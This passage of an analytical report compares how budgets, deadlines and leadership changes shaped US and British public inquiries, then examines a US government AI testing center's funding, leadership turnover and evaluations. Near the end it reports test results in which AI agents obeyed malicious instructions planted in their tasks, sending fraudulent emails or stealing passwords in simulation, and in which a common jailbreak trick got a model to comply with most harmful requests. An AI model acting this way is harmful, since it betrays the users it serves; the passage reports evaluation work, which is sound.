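On the first day John Lehman, a Republican member, said the city's emergency command system was "not worthy of the Boy Scouts". The local press was furious. The next day the members questioned Rudolph Giuliani, who had been mayor on September 11, gently. Kean and Hamilton later called this questioning a low point and admitted in their book that they had not got all the information they needed on the public record. They wrote that it was very hard to ask tough questions in New York without seeming to attack the police and firefighters themselves.

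Nothing suggests that more time or money would have made the commissioners braver that day. The damage to the report itself was smaller, because two of its recommendations addressed emergency command and radio communications.

### Why the report blames so few people

Kean and Hamilton wrote in the preface that their aim was not "to assign individual blame". Zelikow defends a slightly different aim, which was to set out what people had done with the information they had and let readers decide who was culpable. The report gave false names to a few junior officials because Zelikow feared putting a "mark of Cain" on them and their families. Falkenrath (2004), in *The 9/11 Commission Report*, praised the history in the first nine chapters but complained that the analysis of the government's failures did not identify which officials were responsible.

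May, who helped edit every chapter, thought the report "probably too balanced". One of the two reasons he gives is unanimity. The plot developed under both Clinton and Bush, so the drafters could offset a point against one president with a point against the other, and they cut adjectives that might start an argument. As a result, the report sometimes puts conflicting statements side by side. For example, it suggests that the public's cynical reaction to Clinton's 1998 missile strikes probably affected later decisions about using force, then adds that Berger said he felt no constraint. May complains that the reader "has to guess" which to believe.

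The members also avoided asking whether American foreign policy had contributed to the anger behind the attacks, because they thought the subject too controversial. May agreed with the report that the policy had not been the main motive, but he thought the report gave readers too little of the opposing evidence.

May's second reason also involves the deadline, which had favored hiring people from the national security agencies. Many felt loyal to their agencies, and some expected to return. When they drafted together, they softened the criticism with praise, and May thought some of the praise was undeserved. This is the clearest case of a starting constraint weakening the findings, in this case through the choice of staff.

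### Which causes the evidence supports

| Gap | Best-supported cause | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|
| No access to detainees or CIA tapes | Withheld access | The CIA says nobody asked for tapes; May says the members should have fought for access to the prisoners |
| NSA files read late | Too little time | Some staff blamed poor management of the work |
| Saudi links | Limited access abroad | Graham thought the existing evidence was already strong |
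| False air defense accounts | Inaccurate testimony and slow release of records, mostly overcome by subpoena | Whether officials lied |
| Soft questioning of Giuliani | Fear of public anger | Little; Kean and Hamilton admit it |
| Few individuals blamed | Wish for unanimity, and staff drawn from the agencies | Zelikow says it was right to leave blame to readers |

The table does not include funding. The extra money arrived before the main round of interviews, and nobody traces a particular gap to the budget.

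The effect of the change of leaders is harder to judge. Kean and Hamilton sought unanimity from their first phone call, which made the report somewhat less candid but also made its recommendations much harder for either party to dismiss. Under Kissinger and Mitchell, the Commission might have produced a blunter report or two separate ones, which Congress could have ignored.

### Were the recommendations any good?

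Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, was the best-known critic of the Commission's recommendations. In his review for the New York Times Book Review, published a month after the report, he objected to the pursuit of unanimity. He also thought it a mistake to have the same people investigate the attacks and propose reforms, because how they describe a problem will influence the solution they choose.

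Dynamist Blog's *Dynamist Dissent on the 9/11 Commission* quotes the core of Posner's main argument, which was about the new intelligence director. The Commission believed that nobody had put the clues together because no single person was in charge. Posner answered that there was too much information for any database or network to hold and analyze, that agencies had good security reasons not to share everything, and that a new director would change neither fact. He expanded the review into a book in which, according to the Hoover Institution, he called the Commission's analysis superficial and accused Congress of exaggerating the benefits of central control.

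Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, went further, alleging that the staff had wanted a new director from the beginning and had shaped their criticism of the CIA's analysis to justify one. Zelikow replied that neither he, his deputy nor May had started with that aim. He said the proposal rested mainly on other findings, about how badly the agencies worked together and how much one CIA director had to manage. Kean and Hamilton wrote in their book that at the start of 2003 they would have thought such a recommendation unlikely. Zelikow also pointed out that a later commission on weapons intelligence, whose methods Pillar admired, had used similar reasoning to propose a center of its own.

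These replies address Pillar's criticism better than Posner's. Zelikow told Shenon that he had never believed a Director of National Intelligence would have prevented the attacks. The reform may still have been worthwhile, but it does not follow from the account in the report's earlier chapters, a complaint Falkenrath had already made about the recommendations in general. The commission's short term may have contributed to this weakness, since Zelikow said serious work on the recommendations began only in 2004, which left less than five months before the original deadline. But Posner objected to the idea itself, and would presumably have rejected it even if the commission had studied it for five years.

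### The argument over the staff director

Shenon's book, *The Commission* (2008), concentrates on Zelikow, who had written a book with Rice and had spent about a month working on the incoming Bush administration's transition. According to a summary of Shenon's account at History News Network, some investigators felt they could not discuss Rice's performance openly in front of Zelikow. Shenon also reported that Zelikow had at least four private conversations with Karl Rove, Bush's political adviser, and tried to insert a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda into a staff statement.

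Zelikow said Kean and Hamilton knew about his work on the transition before they hired him. He took no part in the Commission's work on that period and testified about it under oath. He remembered a single exchange with Rove, about papers for a presidential library. He said the argument over Iraq was mainly about whether a couple of accurate sentences belonged in a statement about diplomacy, and he later agreed with the colleagues who wanted them moved. History News Network's *Philip Zelikow*, a reply by his supporters, also rejects the claim that he pushed the staff to find a link.

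The Commission's members answered Shenon together in February 2008. They said there was no basis for his allegations of bias and that people should judge Zelikow by the quality of the report. Thirteen senior staff members agreed in *Statement in Defense of Philip Zelikow* (Kojm, Marcus and colleagues). All of them were defending their own work, but Daniel Marcus is a useful witness because he became general counsel after Democratic members demanded someone who could balance Zelikow. The Federation of American Scientists, which had no stake in the report, judged in *Inside the 9/11 Commission* (2008) that Zelikow's emails tended to "deflate the more breathless allegations".

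The Iraq charge is hard to reconcile with the final report. Zelikow drafted its conclusion that contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda had never become a working partnership, and the Commission found no credible evidence that Iraq was involved in 9/11. Vice President Cheney publicly attacked that judgment when the staff first published it.

The charge that the director protected Rice is harder to dismiss, because May agrees that the report was too kind to senior officials. But May says it was kind to Clinton's advisers as well as Bush's, because it needed ten signatures. A director with no ties to Rice might have sent the members a harsher draft, but the five Republicans would still have had to sign it.

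## Do late, short or cheap inquiries generally produce weaker findings?

The 9/11 Commission is a single case, so it can't show how starting constraints usually affect an inquiry's findings. Researchers have studied commissions in larger numbers since at least 1975, when Thomas Wolanin examined what became of 99 of them. He found that the executive branch or Congress had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half. Most later scholars have also studied whether governments follow an inquiry's advice, and far fewer have studied whether the advice was right.

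### Tama's 51 commissions

In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), the political scientist Jordan Tama examined all 51 commissions that reported on US national security between 1981 and 2006. To count, a commission had to be temporary and purely advisory, include at least one private citizen, and have no more than four years to report.

Tama measured a commission's impact by checking whether the government had adopted its main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials, and asked them to rate impact from one to five. *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of Tama's book, reports some of the scores. The 9/11 Commission scored highest at 4.61, a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest at 1.33, and the median was 2.95.

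Tama's statistical chapter, *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, finds that commissions tended to have more impact when a disaster or scandal had prompted them, when the executive branch rather than Congress had created them, and when they had a narrow mandate. It also tests whether members' expertise explains the impact instead, and concludes that most commissions owe their influence more to political credibility than to specialist knowledge.

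These results make a short term look like less of a handicap. Tama thinks executive commissions do better partly because they start sooner and finish while politicians still feel pressure to act. A tight deadline might therefore help get recommendations adopted even if it makes the report worse. None of his hypotheses concerns money, but he puts the commissions' average cost at $3 million, the same as the 9/11 Commission's initial budget.

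The 9/11 Commission fits the theory poorly because Congress created it and gave it a very broad mandate. Tama accepts that the conditions of a commission's creation alone don't determine its impact and that "much also depends on how the panel carries out its charge".

The ratings are also fairly rough. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, points out that Tama interviewed a median of six people about each commission, and as few as two about some. A 2000 commission on terrorism scored 3.08, which is odd because the government adopted none of its main proposals over the next year and a half. A 1996 commission on intelligence scored only 2.78, although Johnson thinks it quietly improved how the agencies worked. He was on that commission's staff, so he may be generous to it.

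Tama's most useful result for judging the phrase "set up to fail" is that commissions politicians formed to deflect pressure led to more reform, across the sample, than commissions they formed to change policy. For example, President Bush created a commission in 2004 on the faulty intelligence about Iraqi weapons, mainly to relieve political pressure on himself, and its mandate left out how his White House had used the intelligence. Officials still told Tama that its report led directly to new national security divisions in the FBI and the Justice Department.

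All of this evidence is about whether anyone acted on an inquiry's findings, which is separate from whether the findings were correct. In January 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission warned that a catastrophic terrorist attack on the United States was likely without major security reforms. The warning was accurate, but almost nobody acted on it until after the September 11 attacks eight months later.

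### What other researchers have measured

Amy Zegart reached a gloomier conclusion than Tama. She studied twelve commissions and task forces that examined US intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the September 11 attacks. Most recommended much the same reorganization, and the agencies carried out very little of it. Tama attributes the disagreement partly to Zegart's stricter standard, since she asked whether agencies had implemented a proposal and he asked only whether the government had adopted it. He also notes that most of her commissions worked without a crisis to push politicians to act. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither scholar assessed the quality of the proposals.

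In *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010) studied why governments appoint inquiries. He compared British controversies that led to an inquiry with a random sample drawn from 620 that did not. The wish to avoid blame in the short term, the amount of press coverage and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the decision. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, a more recent study of Chile between 1990 and 2022, adds that governments avoid appointing commissions when handing a subject to experts looks riskier than keeping it. Neither study measures the quality of findings, but they do show that politicians choose which subjects get an inquiry, so inquiries are not a random sample.

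Stark (2019), in *Policy learning and the public inquiry*, came closer to measuring quality. He chose four inquiries because each was followed by a similar crisis that tested its lessons. They covered the SARS outbreak in Canada, floods in Britain, bushfires in Australia and an earthquake in New Zealand. He interviewed 100 people, including inquiry staff, the officials who carried out the reforms and some outside experts.

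Stark found practical improvements that worked in all four cases. After the 2007 floods, for example, the British inquiry led to a Flood Forecasting Centre that put river specialists and weather forecasters in one team. Twelve intense storms struck England and Wales in the winter of 2013–14 and flooded 11,000 properties, and one official recalled the centre warning of a storm before it had formed. In Australia, a 2015 fire destroyed 116 houses in two seaside settlements but killed nobody, which the people Stark interviewed credited to the new warning system.

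The inquiries did much less to challenge the values behind a policy. Their staff preferred modest recommendations because these were harder for officials to shelve. A former farmers' union official told Stark that if the flood inquiry had raised climate change, the argument over it would have overshadowed everything else. Many of Stark's witnesses were judging reforms they had helped to carry out, though he checked their claims with outsiders. He assessed the inquiries' recommendations rather than their accounts of what had gone wrong, and did not set out to compare well-funded inquiries with poorly funded ones.

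In *Investigations Done Right and Wrong*, Light (2013) directly rated the quality of 100 investigations by Congress and presidents between 1945 and 2012, using eleven attributes that included thoroughness, seriousness and freedom to investigate. He rated their impact separately. Three-quarters of the investigations in his top group had at least a fair amount of impact, and none in the bottom group did.

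Length is one of Light's eleven attributes, so a long investigation scores higher by definition, and the scores can't be used to test whether extra time improves the findings. Investigations also earn points for being visible and having a well-known leader, neither of which makes a report accurate. Light mentions a budget and staff "equal to the task" as an early sign of quality, but money is not one of his attributes.

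Comparing British inquiries over time is a cruder test. *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025) found that the average cost of an inquiry rose from £8.2 million in the decade to 2014 to £69.4 million in the next decade. Inquiries also became longer. McKee and colleagues see no matching improvement in results, and they cite a count showing that public bodies had adopted only 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations from 29 earlier inquiries. This is weak evidence about the findings, because adoption depends on governments and later inquiries may have had harder subjects. But it does count against the simple belief that spending more on inquiries brings more change.

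*What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 57 studies and grouped them under five main concerns, none of which is money or staffing. It also found that researchers know very little about how inquiries work internally, because most studies rely on the published reports. That gap is serious, since the Nuffield Foundation's *Public inquiries* (2026) is surely right that every other aim of an inquiry depends on uncovering the truth.

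### Seven inquiries with different constraints

Without a large study of accuracy, the next best approach is to compare individual inquiries that had very different starting conditions. The seven below are not a random sample, so they can show that a late or short inquiry sometimes gets things right, but not how often.

Delay is the time from the event to the order, law or announcement that created the inquiry. The starting event is the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers for the financial crisis inquiry, and the invasion of Iraq for the last two inquiries. McKee and colleagues complain that British inquiries don't record costs consistently, and American commissions often borrow staff and offices, so the table gives a cost only where a reasonably firm figure exists.

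| Inquiry | Delay | Time to report | Cost | Power to compel evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts Commission (Pearl Harbor) | 11 days | 36 days | – | Yes | Congress's later inquiry rejected its main charge |
| Kemeny Commission (Three Mile Island) | 14 days | 202 days | – | Yes | Main account stands, but the reactor damage proved worse |
| Rogers Commission (Challenger) | 6 days | 123 days | – | No | Physical cause stands; critics dispute its account of management |
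| Columbia board | Same day | 206 days | $152.5 million expected, including recovery of wreckage | No | Physical cause stands |
| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission | 8 months | 20 months | About $10 million | Yes | Members split six to four over the causes |
| Commission on Wartime Contracting | Nearly 5 years | 43 months | – | No | Estimated that waste and fraud had cost $31–60 billion |
| Iraq Inquiry (Britain) | 6 years | 7 years | Over £10 million | No | Detailed and highly critical account |

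More constrained inquiries did not consistently produce weaker findings. The inquiries that started fastest include the least accurate one in the table and two of the most accurate. The two that started slowest both produced substantial reports, though neither could compel testimony.

### Pearl Harbor in five weeks

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. On December 18 President Franklin Roosevelt appointed a commission of Owen Roberts, a Supreme Court justice, and four senior military officers to find out whether mistakes or neglect by Army or Navy personnel had contributed to the disaster. Congress quickly gave the commission the power to compel testimony. The commission heard 127 witnesses, many of them in Hawaii, and reported on January 23, 1942. It found the two commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, guilty of dereliction of duty and largely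 cleared the leadership in Washington.

The commission had missed some of the most important evidence. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year, and officers in Washington had not passed several revealing ones to Kimmel and Short. In one, from September 1941, Tokyo asked its Honolulu consulate to report where ships lay in the harbor. Roberts later testified that he had not seen the decoded messages. After the war a joint committee of Congress examined them in public. In July 1946 its majority concluded that the two commanders had made errors of judgment but had not been derelict in their duty. The majority also criticized the War and Navy departments.

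Secrecy probably hurt the inquiry more than its short, five-week schedule did. If the commission had published anything about the codebreaking, Japan would have changed its codes, so even a year-long inquiry would have met the same obstacle during the war. Roosevelt's order also pointed the members toward the armed forces and away from diplomats and the White House. The congressional committee had about ten months and access to the decoded messages, so comparing the two inquiries can't separate the effect of time from the effect of access.

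The influence of the Pearl Harbor inquiries had little to do with their accuracy. Kimmel and Short retired within six weeks of the Roberts report. Light puts the later congressional investigation, which had much better evidence, among investigations with little or no impact.

### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. President Ronald Reagan gave a commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, 120 days to find out why. The members first expected to rely heavily on NASA's own investigation. But in their second week, they learned in a closed session that engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the booster rockets, had argued the night before the launch against launching in such cold weather. Rogers asked NASA to keep anyone involved in the launch decision off its internal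 investigation, and the commission took on much more of the investigating itself.

The physical cause of the Challenger disaster was relatively easy to find. Film showed smoke and then flame at a joint in the right-hand booster, and tests showed that the rubber seals in these joints lost their springiness in the cold. The Rogers Commission reported in June 1986 that the joint had failed, and later evidence has supported that finding.

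The commission's account of NASA's management was more open to dispute. It stressed that warnings had not reached the officials who made the final decision. That October, a House committee instead blamed years of poor technical decisions and did not think better communication would have solved the problem.

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003. Its investigators had nearly three months longer than the Rogers Commission, and their funding paid for work that a cheap inquiry could not have done. More than 25,000 people searched for wreckage. In March they found a data recorder whose readings helped investigators trace the heat damage to the left wing. Cameras had filmed insulating foam hitting that wing during launch, but some engineers doubted that foam could do serious harm. In July the investigators fired a block of it at a wing panel and knocked out a hole about 16 inches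 across.

The board also concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did, and that the agency had never fully corrected the failings behind the loss of Challenger. The Rogers Commission had therefore been right about the seal and at least partly right about the organization, but its work did not prevent a second disaster.

Light's scores for these inquiries are puzzling. He gives the Challenger investigation ten points out of eleven, Three Mile Island four, and Columbia only three, with little or no impact. This is possibly because he scored the primary investigator in each case, often whichever body moved first, which may have been a congressional committee. His figures are therefore poor evidence about the commissions themselves.

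### A commission with money, time and subpoenas

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in May 2009. It appeared to start in a much stronger position than the 9/11 Commission, with a budget of about $10 million, a staff of dozens and the power to issue subpoenas. It interviewed more than 700 witnesses and held 19 days of public hearings.

Democratic leaders chose six of the commission's members and Republican leaders chose four, so the Democratic appointees could approve a report without Republican votes. As the December 2010 deadline approached, the commission voted to take more time. A critical commentary from the Hoover Institution described it as "essentially disintegrating". The four Republicans published a short account of their own that month. Only the six Democratic appointees endorsed the official report, published in January 2011. They called the crisis avoidable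 and blamed failures of regulation and reckless risk-taking by banks. Three Republicans wrote a dissent that put more weight on international causes, such as a flood of cheap credit. The fourth, Peter Wallison, wrote a separate dissent blaming government housing policy.

Such a split is unusual. Tama wrote in The Wilson Quarterly (2011) that more than two-thirds of the commissions he had studied reported unanimously. Disagreement doesn't prove that the majority was wrong, and a forced compromise might have been vaguer. Economists still argue about how much each cause contributed to the crisis. But readers did not get one agreed account of it, and more money would hardly have changed that.

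The timing also made the commission's findings less likely to be used. Congress passed its main law on the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010, so even a report delivered by the deadline would have come five months too late to inform it.

### Starting years late

The Commission on Wartime Contracting and the Iraq Inquiry both began long after the events they studied. The delay damaged their evidence less than one might expect, because both relied heavily on documents. The contracting commission could still examine audits and invoices years after the government had paid the contractors. It started too late to save most of the money, but Congress enacted several of its proposals at the start of 2013.

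Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced the Iraq Inquiry in June 2009. Its five members, led by the retired civil servant John Chilcot, depended on voluntary cooperation, but they reviewed about 150,000 government documents. They finished most of their hearings by early 2011. They spent much of the next five years negotiating with officials over what they could publish, especially Tony Blair's notes to President Bush, and giving people they planned to criticize a chance to respond.

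Critics objected to the Chilcot inquiry's secrecy, as Goodwin and colleagues note, and others thought it a lesser form of investigation because no judge led it. Yet its July 2016 report was blunt. The inquiry found that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting peaceful options, and that ministers had described the threat from Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty. It did not rule on whether the war was legal. Because the inquiry had no fixed deadline, restricted access delayed it by years but did not deprive it of much evidence, though Blair had been out of office for nine years by the time it reported. The 9/11 Commission could not have waited so long for access.

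Britain's inquiry into child sexual abuse shows more clearly than any of the seven what happens when an inquiry loses its leaders. Victims objected to the political links of its first two chairs, and both stepped down within months of its creation in 2014. The government restarted it with stronger powers under Lowell Goddard, a New Zealand judge, who resigned in 2016 and complained of the inquiry's "legacy of failure". The inquiry took more than seven years to report, according to McKee and colleagues. Kean and Hamilton, by contrast, took over before the 9/11 Commission had done any work, so they had little to repair.

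### Why cheap inquiries might look worse than they are

Even if a large study found that cheap inquiries produced weaker reports, money might not be the reason. A government that fears an inquiry can give it a small budget and also withhold documents, choose timid members or leave awkward subjects out of the mandate, any of which could weaken the findings.

Small budgets can appear to nearly double the rate of weak findings even when they have no effect. In an invented example, a country holds 100 inquiries and its government fears half of them. It gives small budgets to 40 of the 50 it fears and to 10 of the others. It also withholds documents from the inquiries it fears. Whatever their budget, 60% of those inquiries produce weak findings as a result, compared with 20% of the others. This means 26 of the 50 cheap inquiries produce weak findings, compared with 14 of the 50 well-funded ones.

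The bias can also run the other way. Governments tend to spend more on inquiries into difficult subjects, which are harder to get right, so a study that ignored difficulty might conclude that large budgets cause failure. The best evidence would come from similar inquiries whose budgets differed for an unrelated reason, such as a general spending freeze, but none of these studies had such a sample.

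Final budgets and deadlines are also misleading. The 9/11 Commission got more money and time because it had won enough support to ask for them, and Congress also gave the contracting commission extra time. A researcher who used only final figures would count both as relatively well-resourced, and might credit the money for success that had partly brought in the money. Using the opening budget and original deadline avoids this problem. However, the financial crisis commission took more time because its members could not finish, so an extension isn't always a reward for good work.

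The samples leave out some inquiries. Tama counted only commissions that reported, so one that ran out of money and collapsed would not appear in his data. Nor would an inquiry that was never set up. *Covid-19 Public Enquiries around the World*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, notes that governments often launch an inquiry after an event as large as the pandemic. The United States never set up a national commission on Covid. Philip Zelikow, the 9/11 Commission's former director, led a private group of experts that prepared for one. When no commission came, the group, which had no power to demand documents, published its own conclusions as a book in 2023.

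The attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 is a similar case. Tama argued in *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion* that an independent, bipartisan commission might help bring about reforms. Republican senators blocked the bill that May, and a House committee investigated instead.

*Understanding issue salience, social inequality and the (non) appointment of UK public inquiries* (Thomas and Cooper, 2020) suggests that governments are more likely to appoint an inquiry when the public can identify with the victims, when the failings are visible and when somebody seems to be at fault. Less visible failures that hurt unpopular people may therefore go uninvestigated. If the inquiries that governments block are also the ones they would have under-resourced, looking only at inquiries that took place will make bad starting conditions seem less harmful than they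 are.

### Is a narrow question easier to answer quickly?

The two shuttle inquiries suggest that the strength of an inquiry's findings depends partly on what it has to explain. Both investigated a physical event, and engineers could test their theories by chilling a seal or firing foam at a wing. No experiment of that kind could settle what caused the financial crisis. The law that created the financial crisis commission also listed 22 subjects for it to examine, and its members had about 17 months from appointment to deadline.

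A short inquiry can also be effective when the cause it investigates isn't physical. Britain's Bichard Inquiry of 2004 examined how police forces had handled information about a school caretaker who was later convicted of murdering two girls. It had no power to compel evidence, held only 16 days of public hearings and reported within eight months. McKee and colleagues consider it one of the most effective inquiries Britain has held, and credit it with major changes, including a new system of criminal record checks.

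They think an inquiry's scope and purpose affect its cost and length as much as its legal powers do. Britain's Covid inquiry has to write a full account of the response in all four nations and draw lessons for the next pandemic. Its mandate has 37 sub-clauses on the first task alone. By December 2025 it had cost more than £192 million and held over 200 days of hearings, with the last report not due before 2027. The Dutch Safety Board studied Covid for a much simpler purpose, to prevent a recurrence, and held no public hearings.

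A narrow mandate can also cause an inquiry to miss part of the answer. Roberts had one of the narrowest mandates in the table, and it discouraged him from looking hard at Washington. The Challenger inquiry would have been even quicker if it had stopped at the seal, but it would have missed the engineers' warnings. A Canadian inquiry into contaminated drinking water at Walkerton, Ontario, dealt with this by first establishing what had happened in the town and who was to blame, then separately considering how to protect water across the province.

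Even a physical cause can take years to understand fully. The Kemeny Commission reported seven months after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It explained how a stuck valve and confused operators had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, and it criticized the operators' training and the federal regulator. That account has lasted. But the reactor was sealed and highly radioactive, and engineers didn't discover that about half of the core had melted until they could get cameras and drills inside in the 1980s. More money would not have allowed the commission to see this in 1979.

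## How has the US government's AI testing center fared on its budget and mandate?

CAISSI, the US government's AI testing center, has no closing date, unlike the inquiries compared so far, which each had one report to finish. A small budget or a change of leaders can therefore hold it back in any year. It has had three names since November 2023. In 2026 it lost two directors and largely stopped publishing its results.

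### Three names in three years

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in London on November 1, 2023. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST and asked it to write guidance for testing AI models, help develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers a place to study AI's risks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) recounts that leading developers volunteered to share details of their models with the center under President Joe Biden.

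The first renaming, in June 2025, also changed the mandate. The new Center for AI Standards and Innovation was to focus on risks it could demonstrate, such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, compare American models with foreign ones, and resist foreign rules that might burden American companies. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* justifies more money for the center partly as a way to secure American "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". An office that promotes American AI has a reason to keep quiet about the technology's flaws.

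The second renaming seems to have changed little except the center's name. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes an order telling the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The center had its current name by October 2026, and NIST lists much the same tasks for it as before. Roll Call reports that H.R. 9363, a House bill that would write the center into law, would give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

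### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave the center, which tests frontier models, $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice, and Science Bill* quotes the 2026 agreement, which sets a minimum for NIST's AI research ("no less than" $55 million) but a maximum for the center ("up to" $10 million).

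The center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to government computer systems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the total for 2026 at about $15 million. The 9/11 Commission's budget, by contrast, grew fivefold in less than a year and a half.

| Source of the figure | Amount per year | Status |
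|---|---|---|
| Congress, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million | Enacted |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Passed a House committee in June 2026 |
| NIST's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Congress has not decided |
| Rep. Jay Obernolte | About $100 million | Offered as an amendment, then withdrawn |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | Proposal for a larger center |

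These figures are hard to compare because they cover different things. The $20 million in H.R. 9363 reflects a House rule rather than an estimate of what the center needs. Transformer explains that the rule kept the bill's sponsors from going above a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote the bill, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know the right amount. The committee then approved the bill unanimously. If it becomes law, it will only authorize the spending, and Congress will still have to provide the money in a separate bill each year.

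NIST's request is the most detailed of the proposals. It would add $16 million to a base of $11 million and create 34 posts, including two senior specialists in offensive hacking. *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by NIST's budget office (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives the new total as $28 million. Only about a third of the increase would go to pay and benefits, with much of the rest going to research contracts, equipment and other services. With the extra money, NIST expected to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year by 2029, compared with four and five without it.

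The highest salary listed for the new scientists is $169,279. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing in July that it was hard to recruit testing experts who could easily earn more at private companies. He hoped to bring them in for "tours of duty" and agreed that the center could use more resources.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates the cost of a much bigger center, with 80 to 150 technical staff and a computing facility secure enough to keep out foreign governments' hackers. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, which the center could not hold safely without such a facility. Its computing cluster could be modest, perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, but would take a long time to build. The memo's budget comparisons date from mid-2025, and more capable models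 may have made both testing and security more expensive since then.

Congress has not settled the center's funding for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The House committee approved its bill in the spring, with $725 million for NIST's laboratories, close to the $729 million requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on November 12 and expressed support for AI research at NIST in its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The two chambers differ more on science funding in general. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that the Senate committee, unlike the House, wants modest increases for two other science agencies.

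The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11 and generally keeps agencies at the previous year's funding level. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described the funding levels as still unsettled in November. The center therefore began fiscal 2027 without the increase that the administration, the bill's sponsor and the senior Democrat on the House science committee all say they want.

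### Two directors in one year

In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward that company. Chris Fall took over but resigned within months. By November the head of NIST was also serving as the center's acting director.

The 9/11 Commission also lost its first leaders almost immediately, but Kissinger and Mitchell chose to withdraw, and did so before the Commission had an office or staff. Their successors, Kean and Hamilton, stayed to the end. The center was already testing models when the White House removed Burns, and the next director also left. A future director has reason to wonder what could get them dismissed, whereas Kissinger's and Mitchell's withdrawals gave Kean and Hamilton no such worry. Britain's child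 abuse inquiry is a closer comparison because it kept losing chairs after it had opened.

A testing office depends less on its director than a commission does on its chair. Kean and Hamilton, who led the 9/11 Commission, had to get ten politicians to sign one report. Much of the center's work depends on its technical staff, whom Transformer describes as among the strongest in Washington. In July they still included Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who previously led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. ABC News has since reported departures, so the center may be losing this advantage.

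The White House has also taken a more direct role in running the center. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. According to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. In a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

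### What the center found about DeepSeek

The center's early published work included tests of two American models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which it ran with its British counterpart in late 2024. In the Anthropic test, publicly known tricks usually got past the model's built-in safeguards.

The center's best-known evaluation since its first renaming, published on September 30, 2025, examined DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. It ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, through 19 sets of tests. Some were public, and the center had built others with universities and federal agencies.

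The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test of ability. The gap was widest in programming and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The testers also compared costs on 13 of the test sets and found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. This result covers only one of the four American models, so it doesn't show that American models were cheaper in general.

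The security results were more striking. In one test, AI agents working on a user's task encountered malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to obey them. Some sent fraudulent emails or stole passwords in the simulation. When testers made openly harmful requests using a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

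This was useful work on a small budget, and it passes the test of candour. But criticizing a Chinese company took little courage in Washington, and Lutnick presented the results as evidence of American dominance. The evaluation gives little idea of how the center would handle equally bad results for an American company that the administration wanted to help.

### After the reports stopped

In June 2026 the administration ordered the center to stop publishing its assessments. Shortly before that, a June 2 executive order told the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability. Under the executive order, the NSA director decides when to share assessments from this process with developers and researchers.

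Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios in protest on June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted that the NSA should be involved but asked them to let the center publish as much as possible. He argued that publishing findings helps outside researchers and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models, citing the September 2025 evaluation and a May 2026 evaluation of a newer DeepSeek model.

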